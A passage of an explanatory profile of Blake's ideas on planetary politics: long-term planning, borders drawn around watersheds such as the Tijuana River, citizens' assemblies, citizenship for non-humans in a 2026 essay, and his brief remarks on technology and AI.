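Schulz-Forberg asked whether the program had a policy director to take its ideas to governments. Blake said it didn't, and that it was not yet trying to affect policy except by "seeding ideas". A legislator who needs advice on tomorrow's budget vote would call a different think tank. Blake again put the changes he wants decades or centuries away, and he thinks they first need broad public support for the basic idea that people are part of the living world and depend on it. With several of the program's fellows, he is trying to persuade civil society groups and philanthropists to plan over decades instead of quarters or three-to-five-year periods.

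This kind of patience has a precedent. Blake blames neoliberalism for defeating an earlier planetary movement, and neoliberals spent decades developing their ideas in seminars and think tanks before governments adopted them. But on Blake's timescale, the program could be having no effect and nobody would know for a generation, whereas a funder can at least find out when a short plan has failed.

### Borders that follow rivers

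In the same interview, Blake argued that many political boundaries are in the wrong place for today's problems. He recalled Gellner's definition of nationalism and described how governments tried to put it into practice. They moved borders to match the people after the First World War, and moved people to match the borders after the Second. He added that "moving" was a very gentle word for what happened. He left aside the countries where colonial authorities drew lines on a map. The people who set these borders did not consider watersheds, so he sees little reason to expect the borders to suit water management.

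His example is San Diego and Tijuana, which he regards as effectively one city with an international border through it. The Tijuana River, birds and infections all cross that border. Blake would like a single authority to cover both sides on certain issues. Inside a country, the same reasoning might lead to a government for Cascadia, an ecological region that includes Washington, Oregon and parts of northern California.

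Countries can manage a river together without moving the border, as Blake's example of the old Rhine commission shows. The United States and Mexico also have a joint commission, which treats some of Tijuana's sewage on the American side, but sewage in the Tijuana River has still closed beaches south of San Diego for years. This supports Blake's complaint about divided authority, but part of the difficulty is paying for pipes and treatment plants, which a new boundary would not fund.

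Schulz-Forberg wondered whether every problem would then need its own administrative unit. Blake answered that people would have to decide which problems mattered most, so politics would remain central. The history he tells also gives reason for caution, because governments caused great suffering when they made borders fit nations. People who have built their lives around the present borders may resist redrawing them around rivers.

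### Citizens chosen by lot

Blake also wants democracies to rely on more than elections, a subject covered by a separate Institute program, Renovating Democracy. He joked that America's founders would recognize a modern election, because little has changed in 250 years except that computers now count the votes. He would add citizens' assemblies, in which a random cross-section of the public meets over several weekends to hear from experts and work out a solution. He says research shows that the results are less polarizing and leave people happier. He can even imagine a legislature of randomly selected citizens who serve for two, four or six years. But he would not abolish elections, and he thinks a country still needs an executive that can act quickly in a war or at the start of a pandemic.

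He points to Ireland and France as places where assemblies have worked. In Ireland, an assembly helped bring about the 2018 referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. The French case is less encouraging, since the government adopted only part of what the citizens' climate convention proposed in 2020. In both countries, elected politicians decided what to do with the recommendations. A legislature chosen by lot would not have that weakness, but no modern country has replaced its parliament with one.

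### "The Politics of the Planetary"

Blake and Gilman returned to political theory in *The Politics of the Planetary*, an October 2026 essay. It begins with *Mémoires*, a 1959 art book by Guy Debord and Asger Jorn, whose sandpaper cover scratched the books beside it on the shelf. They argue that the idea of the planetary does the same to the older ideas of Western political thought. Having applied the idea to sovereignty in their book, they apply it here to the citizen, the nation, the state, freedom and the political. They think the traditional categories were made for humans in bounded territories, and so do not fit an Earth that existed long before people and will outlast them.

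A citizen, for example, belongs to a particular community and has rights against its authorities. This leaves out people such as a rice farmer in the Ganges Delta whose fields are turning salty because of emissions elsewhere. Citizenship also excludes future generations, who will have to live with the results of what people do now, and the non-human world, which Blake and Gilman think deserves political power. They cite the philosopher Bruno Latour's proposal for a Parliament of Things, which would include more than people.

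They acknowledge that the idea of citizenship centres on an adult who can speak, and that planetary systems cannot take on obligations in return for rights. This is a stronger objection to representing the carbon cycle than to representing a gorilla. Babies are citizens although they can't speak or owe anyone anything, because adults can look after their interests. A guardian could do something similar for a gorilla, which can be hungry or hurt. The carbon cycle can't be either, so its guardian would really be deciding what was good for the people and animals that depend on it.

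The unborn are an easier case, because a government can have duties to them without making them citizens. In her Lagoonscapes article, Fernandez de Cordoba Farini cites a 2015 Welsh law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions.

### Technology and AI

Blake seems to have said little in public about AI. He mostly discusses technology as a way of observing the planet or as part of what now shapes it. He told Scott that no individual can perceive that the Earth has warmed by 1.1 or 1.2 degrees Celsius, which is why planetary sapience depends on machines.

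Blake told Swissnex that data, "to some extent", moves around the planet outside human intentions, as viruses and carbon do. The qualification is needed because people usually send data on purpose, and a government can block it at the border, as China does with many foreign websites. In that respect data has more in common with traded goods than with carbon. In the same interview he described the technosphere, the total of human-made things, as a planetary force that by some estimates now outweighs all living matter. In an essay for *Noema* in July 2024, he wrote that he never knew he lived in an oil town until he went looking for the hidden infrastructure of fossil fuel production.

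His most direct remark about AI came in the interview with Schulz-Forberg, when he explained why democracies everywhere are in difficulty. He mentioned economic inequality, the information system created by the internet and social media "and now of course AI", and vast technical systems that leave people feeling powerless. He did not elaborate on AI's role, and he did not mention AI when he described the gorillas' wallets, although Ledgard's project depends on it. In the October 2026 essay, he and Gilman accept that technology may eventually let non-humans "speak" in ways people can understand, but they do not think this would enable planetary systems to take on a citizen's obligations.
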